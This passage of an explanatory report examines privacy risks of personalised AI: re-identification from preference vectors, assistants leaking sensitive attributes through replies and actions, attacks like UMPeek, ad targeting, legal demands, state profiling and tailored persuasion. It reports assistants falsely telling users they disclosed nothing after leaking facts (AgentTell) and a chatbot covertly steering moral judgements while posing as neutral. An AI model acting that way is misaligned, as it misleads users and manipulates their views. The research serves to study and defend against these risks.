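Memorization of this kind doesn't identify anyone. The less-educated group made up about 14 per cent of some 770 people, so placing someone in it would leave more than 100 candidates. The researchers could measure memorization because they had 25 models and knew whose data had gone into each. An outsider normally has one model and must supply the prompt and both answers to run a test. Even a correct result shows only that the comparison was in the training data. To link it to a person, the attacker must know from another source who made the choice.

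### Matching a vector to its owner

Re-identification means linking data stripped of names to a particular person. Suppose someone steals a file of nameless user vectors and the base reward functions, and also knows a few of their target's choices, perhaps from screenshots the target posted. The thief can then calculate how probable those choices would be under each vector.

In the example with bluntness and length, one user had an 82 per cent chance of picking answer A and the other about 5 per cent. If the target picked A, that choice is more than 16 times as probable under the first user's vector as under the second's. The thief could multiply the probabilities of several of the target's choices under each vector, then rank all the vectors in the file by the result.

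The classic demonstration that a few preferences can identify a person used film ratings. Netflix had released its subscribers' ratings, without their names, for a public competition. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a subscriber's combination of ratings was often so distinctive that someone who knew a few of them could find that subscriber's record and see everything else the person had rated.

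*Encoded but Exposed* shows that hiding the films' names as well may not help. In its experiments on MovieLens, the attacker has a table of ratings in which an embedding of the film's description replaces each title. The attacker embeds public information about films with the same language model and looks for the closest matches. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the embedded descriptions included titles, an attacker who had only a list of titles scored between 0.91 and 1. With no titles on either side and descriptions from different sources, the scores were still between 0.61 and 0.82.

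The attacker then takes a few films the target is known to have rated and searches the table for users who gave the same ratings to similar films. The target rose rapidly in the ranking as the attacker knew more of their ratings. Removing titles, actors' names and other obvious clues from the descriptions largely defeated an attacker who had only titles, but not one who had descriptions. It also made the recommendations worse.

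In both cases the attacker searched a table of ratings. A user vector is a much rougher summary of a person and may not be stable enough to match. Chen and colleagues could not recover individual weights from the short histories in PRISM. With histories that short, someone comparing vectors to link a person's old account to a new one would do little better than guess.

Exact copies of a user's preference vector are easier to link. A vector stored to many decimal places may be unique, so if a company gives the same file to two partners, they can match their records without understanding the numbers. They still couldn't name the person behind a record unless one of them knew whose it was.

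### How many choices single someone out

One bit of information halves the number of people someone could be. Singling out one of 8 billion people therefore takes

log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits

A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so the 15 choices that PReF used to fit each volunteer's weights give at most 15 bits. Fifteen choices have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns, and if the world's population were spread evenly over them, about 244,000 people would share each one. The fitted weights can't hold more information about the volunteer than the choices do, however many decimal places they have, because a program computes them from those choices.

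The real figure is lower. If 90 per cent of people pick the same answer, the choice gives only 0.47 bits of information on average. If someone's answer to a question about abortion determines their answer to the next question, the second answer adds no information.

People are also inconsistent, which makes it harder for an attacker to match choices from two different occasions. If a person would repeat each choice 90 per cent of the time, each choice gives about 0.53 bits of identifying information, even if the population splits evenly on every question and the questions are unrelated. Fifteen choices then give about 8 bits, which narrows 8 billion people to roughly 31 million. If the person would repeat only 75 per cent of their choices, each gives 0.19 bits, and 15 leave more than a billion people.

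A year of choices could contain enough information to identify a person. At 0.53 bits per choice, reaching 33 bits would take about 62 choices, and at 0.19 bits, about 175. These totals are correct only if every choice adds new information. If people's preferences differ in only a few ways, later choices will mostly repeat what earlier ones have shown.

An attacker usually has to search only a limited group of people. Identifying one person among 30,000 users of a service takes just under 15 bits of information, and identifying one of the 28 volunteers in the PReF study takes fewer than 5. If the attacker knows that the target is in the dataset, a modest number of the target's choices may be enough to identify them.

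The prompts that people write can add far more identifying information than their choices. A prompt that mentions that the writer lives in a town of 8,000 people narrows the candidates from 8 billion to 8,000, which provides about 20 bits of information. If it also mentions a job that one resident in a thousand has, about eight candidates are left.

Language models now make it possible to do this kind of search with little effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts identifying details from a person's text, searches for people who match, and then reasons about the best candidates to rule out false matches. Starting only from pseudonymous profiles and conversations, an AI agent with internet access re-identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in an Anthropic interview project conducted by AI,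 with high precision. The same work would take a human investigator hours.

Lermen and colleagues could re-identify people from ordinary writing on any platform, without the table of ratings that the Netflix attack needed. So a company that deletes the names from its comparisons but keeps the prompts, for instance to refit people's weights later, is storing something much easier to trace than the weights.

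## What a personalised assistant's behaviour reveals to others

Most of the attacks described so far need something from inside the company, such as the choices, the vectors or the trained model. A hotel clerk who gets an email from someone's AI assistant has none of these, but can still learn something about that person if the email depends on what the assistant knows about them.

Suppose one in ten of an assistant's users is vegetarian. The assistant books a vegetarian restaurant 90 per cent of the time for vegetarians and 10 per cent of the time for everyone else. Anyone who sees one such booking should raise their estimate of the probability that the user is vegetarian from 10 to 50 per cent. A second vegetarian booking raises it to 90 per cent, if the two choices are independent. The assistant could avoid revealing a user's diet by booking vegetarian restaurants equally often for everyone,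 but then it would be ignoring that diet.

Encrypting the user model, or turning it into numbers nobody can read, doesn't stop an observer from learning about the user through the assistant's behaviour, because the observer doesn't need to see the model. Similarly, *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that language models could infer private attributes from the ads a person was shown. *Personalized Social Recommendations* (2011) proved that any system that bases recommendations on a user's friends must give up some accuracy if it strictly limits what those recommendations reveal about friendships.

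In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for headphones on behalf of invented customers. Each customer's profile implied a spending limit, from $50 to $500, without stating it. Another language model read the conversation with the seller and estimated the limit. Its estimate rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar in the implied limit. It still rose by 93 cents after the researchers removed all descriptions of the customer, such as their occupation, from the conversation. When the shopping model had no profile, but was given a dollar limit and told to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents.

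Alavi and Nozari conclude that the more faithfully an assistant represents someone, the more its behaviour reveals about them. But language models played every part in the experiment, and they may share stereotypes about what a graduate student or a consultant will pay, so an assistant's behaviour probably reveals less about real customers.

### When a disclosure is a privacy violation

Users want some of these disclosures. A caterer, for example, has to know who doesn't eat meat. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes a way to tell acceptable disclosures from harmful ones. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the setting, so privacy doesn't require secrecy.

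A flow of information has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness during a check-up follows the norms of medicine. If the doctor then passes the same information to the patient's employer, that flow breaks those norms. A flow that breaks a norm can still be justified. Under the theory, this depends on who gains and loses from the flow and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

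AI researchers often use the theory more loosely. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine studies that applied it to language models and judged that eight had replaced its definition of privacy with a narrower one, such as keeping sensitive data secret or obeying the law. A test that counts every leak as a violation will therefore count some disclosures the user would have been happy to make.

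### Clues in a single reply

Inferential leakage occurs when a text never states a fact but contains clues that let a reader work it out. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 950 cases. Each case combined one of ten invented people, one of ten sensitive attributes (such as a health condition or a religion) and one of ten routine requests. The assistant's memory held 27 ordinary facts about the person and three records that pointed to the sensitive attribute. A second language model, playing the recipient, read only the assistant's reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender.

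In one case, the assistant's memory of a woman called Paula Phillips included a tax record, text messages and a clinic note about her type 1 diabetes. A coordinator invited her to a conference and asked whether she had any special requirements for the hotel. The assistant asked for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin", vegetarian breakfasts and possibly a late checkout. It didn't mention diabetes, but the recipient's first guess was that she had it.

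A correct guess could also come from luck or from the ordinary facts. The researchers therefore ran each case again without the three sensitive records but with everything else unchanged, and subtracted the rate of correct guesses in these control runs from the original rate. Without the diabetes records, the guesses about Paula mentioned only her vegetarian diet, so the records had caused the leak.

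The table shows the results when the assistants had instructions not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Direct disclosure | Inferential leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The instructions did reduce inferential leakage, which was 40.8 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol without them. Deleting the name of the condition from the stored records made almost no difference, because a record of insulin purchases can lead an assistant to request a refrigerator even when the word "diabetes" has been removed.

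These rates overstate the risk of a single email, because the researchers generated five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. The gap between the two columns also depends on a narrow definition of direct disclosure, which covered only the attribute's name and close variants. A request to store insulin or provide a halal meal therefore counted only as a clue, though many readers would call either one a plain statement. Other clues were subtler, such as asking for less salt on behalf of someone with high blood pressure.

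The researchers also did not ask anyone what they would want to keep private. Someone travelling with insulin might be glad for the hotel to know, but perhaps would not want a coordinator at work to know. Huang and colleagues point out that the assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without saying why.

An assistant's actions can reveal as much about a user as its words. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that operate a web browser and had been instructed not to tell any website the user's personal details. In the scenario about affiliations, the assistant read a trade union's membership list and later registered the user for a community event on another site, where it could register through the union or choose "Continue without an organization". Assistants picked the option that matched the user's organisation in 90.3 per cent of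 sessions. Across all 20 scenarios, they revealed the private fact in 61.1 per cent of sessions. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the assistant then told the user that it had disclosed nothing. These assistants had learned the facts minutes earlier, not from a stored profile, but an assistant that uses a stored profile could reveal facts to a website in the same way.

Software may also detect patterns too faint for a reader to notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one model's routine replies to detect health and financial facts in the model's memory. The classifier's rate of correct detections was 32 percentage points higher than its rate of false alarms. The gap was only 6 points for a language model that judged just the content of the replies.

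### Clues that add up over several requests

A recipient who can send several requests learns more. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack by a business or colleague that the assistant deals with. The attacker can make only ordinary requests and sees only the assistant's replies and visible actions. UMPeek looks for choices the assistant made where a request left them open, treats them as possible clues about the user and keeps the explanations that still fit when the task changes.

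The researchers scored each attack from 0 to 1, deducting for missed and incorrect facts. Across four sets of test conversations and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven rival methods scored 0.100. Several of those rivals were weak baselines because they were designed to extract stored text, which was inaccessible in this test.

A better comparison is between versions of UMPeek. On a smaller set of cases, it scored 0.651 when it chose about 15 follow-up requests based on earlier replies, and 0.281 when it made about the same number in a fixed order. It scored 0.003 using only the text of the first reply. Most of the information came from well-chosen questions, as it did with the recommender that chose which television programmes to ask about.

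Li and colleagues also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with at most three requests per target. UMPeek scored 0.500 on average, against 0.180 for the best competing method. It recovered about half of the facts, but about half of its conclusions were wrong.

The test was small. It covered 20 targets per service, all with synthetic histories, and the services used small language models. On Google's service, the confidence intervals for UMPeek and its rivals overlapped. The researchers included only facts they had confirmed the service still held, so the score doesn't show how much of a person's history is at risk. That share could be small. When they gave 206 facts to OpenClaw, a personal assistant, it retained only 28. They tested 25 of those, and in every case the first reply contained a choice that matched the fact.

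The tested defences support the argument about restaurant bookings. The most effective one compared each choice with what the assistant would have chosen without personal information, and withheld choices that revealed too much about the user. It cut UMPeek's average score to 0.187, but no setting both stopped the leak and left the assistant as useful as before.

### Four channels of leakage

*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) divides such risks into four overlapping channels. The paper reports no experiment, but its argument helps show what the tests above measured. Suppose an assistant can read a calendar that contains a medical appointment.

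- Data-access leakage occurs if the assistant retrieves the appointment, or passes it to another program, when the task doesn't call for it.
- Inferential leakage, in their usage, occurs if the system concludes from the appointment that the user is ill and this goes beyond what the task needs.
- Behavioural leakage occurs if that conclusion changes the assistant's recommendations and somebody else can tell.
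- Compositional leakage occurs if several outputs, each harmless alone, together reveal the illness.

The second name is confusing, because what Huang and colleagues call inferential leakage is called behavioural leakage here. UMPeek exploits the third and fourth channels together, and the attribute inference described in earlier sections belongs to the second. A company could therefore truthfully say it never trained a model on a user's data even if its assistant leaked that data through all four channels.

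### Answers that follow a user's politics

A user's political opinions can also change what a chatbot writes. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, typical Republican or Democratic views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They supplied each set of views once through ChatGPT's memory and once through custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account without stated views.

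When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes, secure borders and less regulation under the Republican instructions, and education for girls, renewable energy and support for human rights groups under the Democratic ones. The memory versions differed in similar ways. But the stated views had no clear effect on which news stories or scientific developments ChatGPT picked, and its answers about the effects of climate change varied little.

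Some of the differences are probably random, because the researchers collected only one answer per version to most questions. The average proportion of words that two answers shared was 0.30 for the two Democratic versions, 0.23 for the two Republican versions, and 0.24 to 0.25 for versions with opposing views. By this crude measure, ChatGPT's answers to the Republican persona were no more alike than its answers to opposing personas. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gives firmer evidence that personas affect a model's answers. This larger experiment gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas and found that their answers to a political questionnaire shifted with the persona, more so in larger models.

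Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did not test whether an outsider could identify a user's politics from the answers. Someone who read the suggestions about churches and borders might well guess the user's politics, but the answer about climate change would be little help.

### What carries over to reward functions

All these assistants worked from text in a memory or the current session, which a language model read before acting. None used a per-user reward function, so none of the percentages apply to such a function.

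Suppose a chatbot writes two drafts and sends the one that a person's reward function scores higher. Anyone who sees both drafts and knows which one it sent has the equivalent of a pairwise comparison. With enough of these comparisons and the base reward functions, they could estimate the person's weights much as the company did from the person's clicks. They might need fewer comparisons than the company did, because a ranking program is more consistent than a person. However, an outsider normally sees only the sent draft and doesn't have the base reward functions.

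Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to recover reward functions from behaviour in simpler settings. Prakash (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, did so in a small grid game and found that existing privacy methods protected the reward less well than they should. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) used a language model's outputs to recover a reward function that distinguished toxic answers from harmless ones. Neither study tried to recover one person's preferences. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* describes an attack that guesses which of two answers someone preferred. The attack needs the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, which a recipient who only reads emails doesn't have.

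Leaks from a reward function would probably also be harder to spot. A written memory contains specific facts, which can lead to distinctive requests, such as one for a refrigerator to store insulin. A reward function's few weights would slightly shift many answers, perhaps towards bluntness or tradition, and an observer might need dozens of answers to notice. In PRISM-X, individual tuning added little to pooled tuning, so current methods may not change answers enough for outsiders to learn much about a user. Methods that fit people better would probably reveal more.

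The risk also depends on who sees the system's output. A chatbot's replies usually go back to the user, who learns nothing new from seeing their own preferences. But other people can learn about the user when the same system writes emails, makes bookings or negotiates prices on the user's behalf.

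## Surveillance by companies and governments

A company can use a preference model to personalise its chatbot, for example by giving blunt answers to a user who likes them. If it uses the same model to tell a government which users dislike authority, it is carrying out surveillance, even though it has collected no new data.

Surveillance means gathering or using information about people to monitor, sort or control them for someone else's purposes. Personalisation is supposed to serve the person the information is about. Advertising falls somewhere in between, since an ad for hiking boots may help a hiker, but the company shows it because an advertiser pays. It also matters whether users can see what a company has recorded about them and refuse its use, because otherwise they can't tell when the purpose changes.

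### What a preference model adds to stored chats

User vectors are so small that eight four-byte weights for each of a billion users take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The weights also put everyone on the same scales, so an analyst can sort millions of people by a single disposition. The analyst couldn't do this directly with chats, because each person talks about different things in different words.

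A preference model can also predict users' answers to questions nobody has asked them. Suppose a government bans a strike and wants to know which of a chatbot's ten million users sympathise with it, although few have mentioned it. An analyst writes two short answers, one supporting the strike and one condemning it, and the shared model scores both. The scores differ only on a base reward function that tracks deference to authority, where the supporting answer scores one point lower. If a user has a weight of −1.5 on that function, the supporting answer's reward is 1.5 points higher for them, and the model predicts an 82 per cent chance that they would pick it. The analyst can repeat the calculation for every user and sort the results.

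This search works only if a base reward function tracks something like deference to authority, and no published experiment has found one that does. Preferring an answer is also weak evidence that someone would join a strike. If sympathisers are rare, many of the people at the top of the list won't be sympathisers.

### Who could get hold of it

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used a per-user reward function for surveillance. The documented cases involve chats, written memories or profiles built from other data.

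The provider already has the vectors and the base reward functions, so it could run a search like the one above for a client without handing over either.

An employer could most easily get access by running the assistant that its staff use at work. It could learn about a job applicant's private account only if the provider sold the information or the applicant handed it over. A company that bought a chatbot provider could acquire the chats, the vectors and the shared model, and might plan to use them differently from the company that users signed up with. Thieves would need the vectors, the matching base reward functions and a way to link each vector to a person. All of these scenarios are only possibilities for preference models.

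Some outside companies already receive pieces of chatbot conversations without buying or stealing them. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) entered a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where the websites sent data. Seventeen shared information with at least one other company. Fifteen sent conversation links or chat identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent snippets of the conversation itself to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did.

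Refusing cookies may do little to limit tracking. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes research by the Spanish institute IMDEA in which 80.8 per cent of third-party services stayed active after the user rejected cookies. A chat link usually opens only for the chat's owner, but a title alone can reveal a diagnosis. These services receive text and identifiers, from which they could build their own profiles, but neither study reports that they receive user vectors.

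### Assistant data and advertising

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to choose the ads and other content they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta promises not to use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects to show people ads, but it does not mention posts and other content in this promise. Users can adjust their ad preferences, although TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that they can't opt out.

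Facebook's revised privacy policy also lets Meta collect the feedback that people give to its AI, along with their prompts and the responses (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). This data could be used to train a preference model, but Meta has not said that it fits reward functions to individuals.

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of ChatGPT's free plan and its cheaper Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below an answer and don't affect its content. OpenAI always uses the current conversation to select ads, and can also use past chats and memories if the user has personalised ads and memory switched on. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

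ChatGPT shows no ads next to conversations about health or politics, but OpenAI doesn't spell out whether an old chat about an illness can influence the ads in a later chat about travel. OpenAI describes what it uses as "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience", which is vague enough to cover many methods. It also shares some user data with other companies to promote its own products on their sites.

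Google has moved more slowly. The October version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that chats with Gemini are not used to show ads and that Google will tell users clearly if this changes. It may change, since a recent Google job listing, quoted in *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini* (Schwartz, 2026), is for an engineering director to "bring advertising to the Gemini app". *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism uncovered the plan and found that chat history would help select the ads, but there is no launch date.

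Google has already loosened its rules for other personal data. Until mid-October 2026, its privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the old wording with the new, which makes an exception if the user lets other Google services that support personalised ads use this data. For example, according to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, a user who connects Photos to Search through Personal Intelligence, which lets Google's AI draw on the user's other apps, may see ads based on some of that data.

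A ban on sensitive topics would do little to limit the use of a preference model. Software can check whether a conversation is about politics and, if so, keep it out of the ad system. A user vector fitted to choices about recipes, travel and office emails would pass that check, even if some of its numbers correlated with how people vote.

Advertisers learn much less than the provider. OpenAI gives them totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no chats or memories. In the simulations in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, an advertiser that could see which individuals responded to its ads predicted a sensitive attribute with an AUC of about 0.64 after 160 campaigns. Reporting only totals removed the data this attack needed. But an advertiser that knows which kind of conversation triggered an ad can still learn something about a person who clicks through to its website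 and buys something.

### Legal demands for chats

Courts and police can get assistant data by ordering the provider to hand it over. In the best-known dispute, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023 and later sought ChatGPT's logs to look for copies of its articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those of chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this would break its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order.

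OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep those it had already saved. Wang then ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million chats and give it to the newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

The newspaper was looking for copied text, not trying to monitor anyone, and user vectors would have been useless to it. But the court's order overrode the deletion choices of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. A similar order could cover user vectors in a lawsuit where people's preferences mattered, such as one about whether an assistant steered its users' opinions.

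Criminal investigators have also asked for chats. Forbes reported in October 2025 that US Homeland Security investigators had obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user suspected of running child-abuse websites. The suspect had described some of their prompts to an undercover agent, so the investigators started with known text and looked for its author. A preference model would allow a much broader search for everyone with a particular disposition. No order for such a search is publicly known. Google tells Gemini users that it processes their information to comply with enforceable government requests, which does not exclude inferred data.

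### GoLaxy and state profiling

The clearest reports of a company profiling political figures are about GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University, found 399 pages of the firm's internal documents. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political and thought leaders. The Record gives the same numbers but describes the 117 as Republicans.

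These reports agree partly because they rely on the same documents and the same two researchers. However, Vanderbilt has released the documents, so others can now check the evidence. Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, has analysed the documents. GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025).

The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy collected the profiles but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because a company that sells influence campaigns has reason to exaggerate what it knows about its targets. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) explains that GoLaxy built the profiles from social media data and used such profiles to approach people through invented AI personas. Nobody has reported that GoLaxy had data on anyone's choices between AI answers or fitted a preference model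 to such data.

Benson and Goldstein also examined leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes censorship and monitoring equipment. Geedge combined internet traffic, location data and social connections into a profile of each citizen. Its researchers explored using language models to predict what people it deemed "harmful" might do next, and with whom. This resembles the imagined search for strike sympathisers, but it relies on people's movements and contacts. It is unclear how well the approach works. In 2024 the researchers complained of a shortage of the chips needed to run large models, and turned towards simpler databases of facts about people.

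A security agency that wanted preference models would need legal power over a chatbot provider, the provider's cooperation or a way to break into its systems. Cooperation may be easy to get in China, where, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), private firms have become a built-in part of state censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

### If the company already has the chats

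A preference vector might seem useless to anyone who can read a person's chats. The chats contain names, illnesses, plans and quarrels that the vector leaves out, and the vector holds no information beyond the choices it was computed from. A language model could read the chats, judge whether the person sympathises with a strike, and quote the passages that support its judgment.

This objection is right for a single suspect, but the computation needed to read everyone's conversations matters when the target is a whole population. If ten million users have each left 100,000 words of conversation, a language model has to process a trillion words for every new question. Scoring the same people with eight weights each takes 80 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second. Geedge's chip shortage suggests that this difference could matter to a real surveillance programme. An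 agency could also avoid most of the computation without using vectors, by having a language model summarise each person's chats once.

The objection fails if a user deletes two years of conversations but the company keeps the user's preference vector. The company no longer has the names and illnesses mentioned in the chats, but it can still predict which of two answers about a strike the user would pick, as accurately as before.

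Deleting the chats can even make the user's position worse. A student who spent weeks practising one side of a debate could have used the chats to show why a weight was misleading. Without them, neither the student nor anyone who relies on the weight can check where it came from.

Companies already store some derived data separately from chats. OpenAI keeps a list of topics for choosing a person's ads. The list has its own delete button, and OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting a chat removes the topics drawn from it. Deleting a Gemini chat stops Google from using it to personalise answers, but if human reviewers have seen the chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Sood (2026) warns in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that data already saved in a person's search history may remain after they disconnect their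 apps.

A surviving vector would still be mostly noise if it was fitted to only a few conversations. Even a reliable vector can't be used to predict anything about the strike once the company has replaced the base reward functions and discarded the old ones.

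## Manipulation aimed at a person's values

A company that can work out which of its users sympathise with a strike could also try to change their minds. Its chatbot might argue against the strike by appealing to loyalty with one user and to fairness with another, depending on which kind of answer each has preferred. It is unclear how much more persuasive this would make the chatbot. Researchers have tested tailored arguments many times, but almost always with other kinds of personal data.

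### One message in three versions

Suppose a town is about to vote on a tax to fund care homes, and a chatbot's user model correctly indicates that a user cares deeply about duty to family.

In the first version, the user asks what the tax would do. The chatbot starts with how the tax could affect the user's ageing parents, then gives its cost and the main objections. This is helpful adaptation, because the chatbot uses the user's values to answer the question they asked and lets them reach their own conclusion.

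In the second version, the campaign for the tax runs the chatbot. The chatbot says so at the start and argues that a decent town looks after its old people. This is persuasion, because the user knows the campaign wants a particular result and can check the argument and reject it.

In the third version, the campaign's chatbot introduces itself as neutral. It brings up the user's parents, hints that only a selfish child would vote no, and leaves out that half the money will go towards the town's debts. This is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, usually by hiding something that would make the person resist. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gives a common objection, that covert emotional steering treats a user as someone to manage rather than someone who makes rational decisions.

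All three versions appeal to family duty, so tailoring doesn't by itself make a message manipulative. Manipulation doesn't require a lie either, since every sentence in the third version could be true. A harder case is a chatbot that admits it works for the campaign but uses a model of the user, which the user doesn't know about, to choose the family argument. The user can't take into account that the campaign picked this argument because of their past choices. Still, the argument may be good, and human canvassers adapt to their listeners too.

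### From approval to persuasion

For a per-user reward function to make manipulation more effective, four things have to be true:

1. The function predicts which answers the person will approve of.
2. An answer the person approves of is more likely to change their mind.
3. Tailoring adds something to what a good generic argument would achieve.
4. Somebody has a reason to use the function this way.

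The first is true only to a limited extent. In tests on real people, pooled models predicted choices almost as well as models with personal information, and nobody has shown that a person's fitted weights track their moral values.

The second is doubtful because people tend to approve of what they already believe. A chatbot that maximised approval would tell a supporter of the strike that the strike is right. To change that user's mind, the company would have to fix the conclusion first and use the reward function only to choose among arguments for it. But if an argument based on loyalty scores higher than one based on fairness, that only means the user would probably pick it over the other. The user may find both unconvincing.

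How much people like a chatbot can also change without affecting how much it persuades them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and personality of a chatbot that talked with people about giving to charity. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on moral judgements. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight events from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

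When discussing four of the events, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Its instructions were to sound neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing, so it was manipulating people in the sense defined above. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Forty-seven participants rated the events again about two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Twenty-six of them had also rated some of the discussed events below 5. For those events, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Average ratings in the control condition did not change significantly. Participants rated the two chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing, so their opinion of a chatbot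 was a poor guide to whether it had influenced them.

The title's claim about "lasting changes in human moral values" goes further than the evidence. The participants were young adults recruited at one university, and the events were minor offences that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale. Someone can decide that a manager's favouritism is less serious than they thought and still value fairness as much as before. The chatbot had a weak and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders.

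The control conversations were about other subjects, so some of the shift may have come from thinking about the event for five more minutes rather than from the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found that high ratings of control events did not drift during the first session but did fall by the follow-up, which makes the two-week result harder to interpret than the immediate one. The chatbot had no information about a participant except their rating of the event, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detailed user model would have helped.

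### What tailoring adds

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

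Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, relative to debates between two people who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
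| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The figure of 81 per cent combines the effect of debating a machine with the effect of personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of the information. The odds were 49 per cent higher with it (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). The original article called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that statement in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no effect of tailoring to a doubling of the odds.

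A far larger study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect more precisely. In it, 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about one or more of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. In the later experiments, these models also received details such as the participant's age, party and ideology.

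A conversation without personal information moved people's opinions by 8.5 points. Adding personal information increased that shift by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%. Telling a model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, moving opinions 2.29 points more than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

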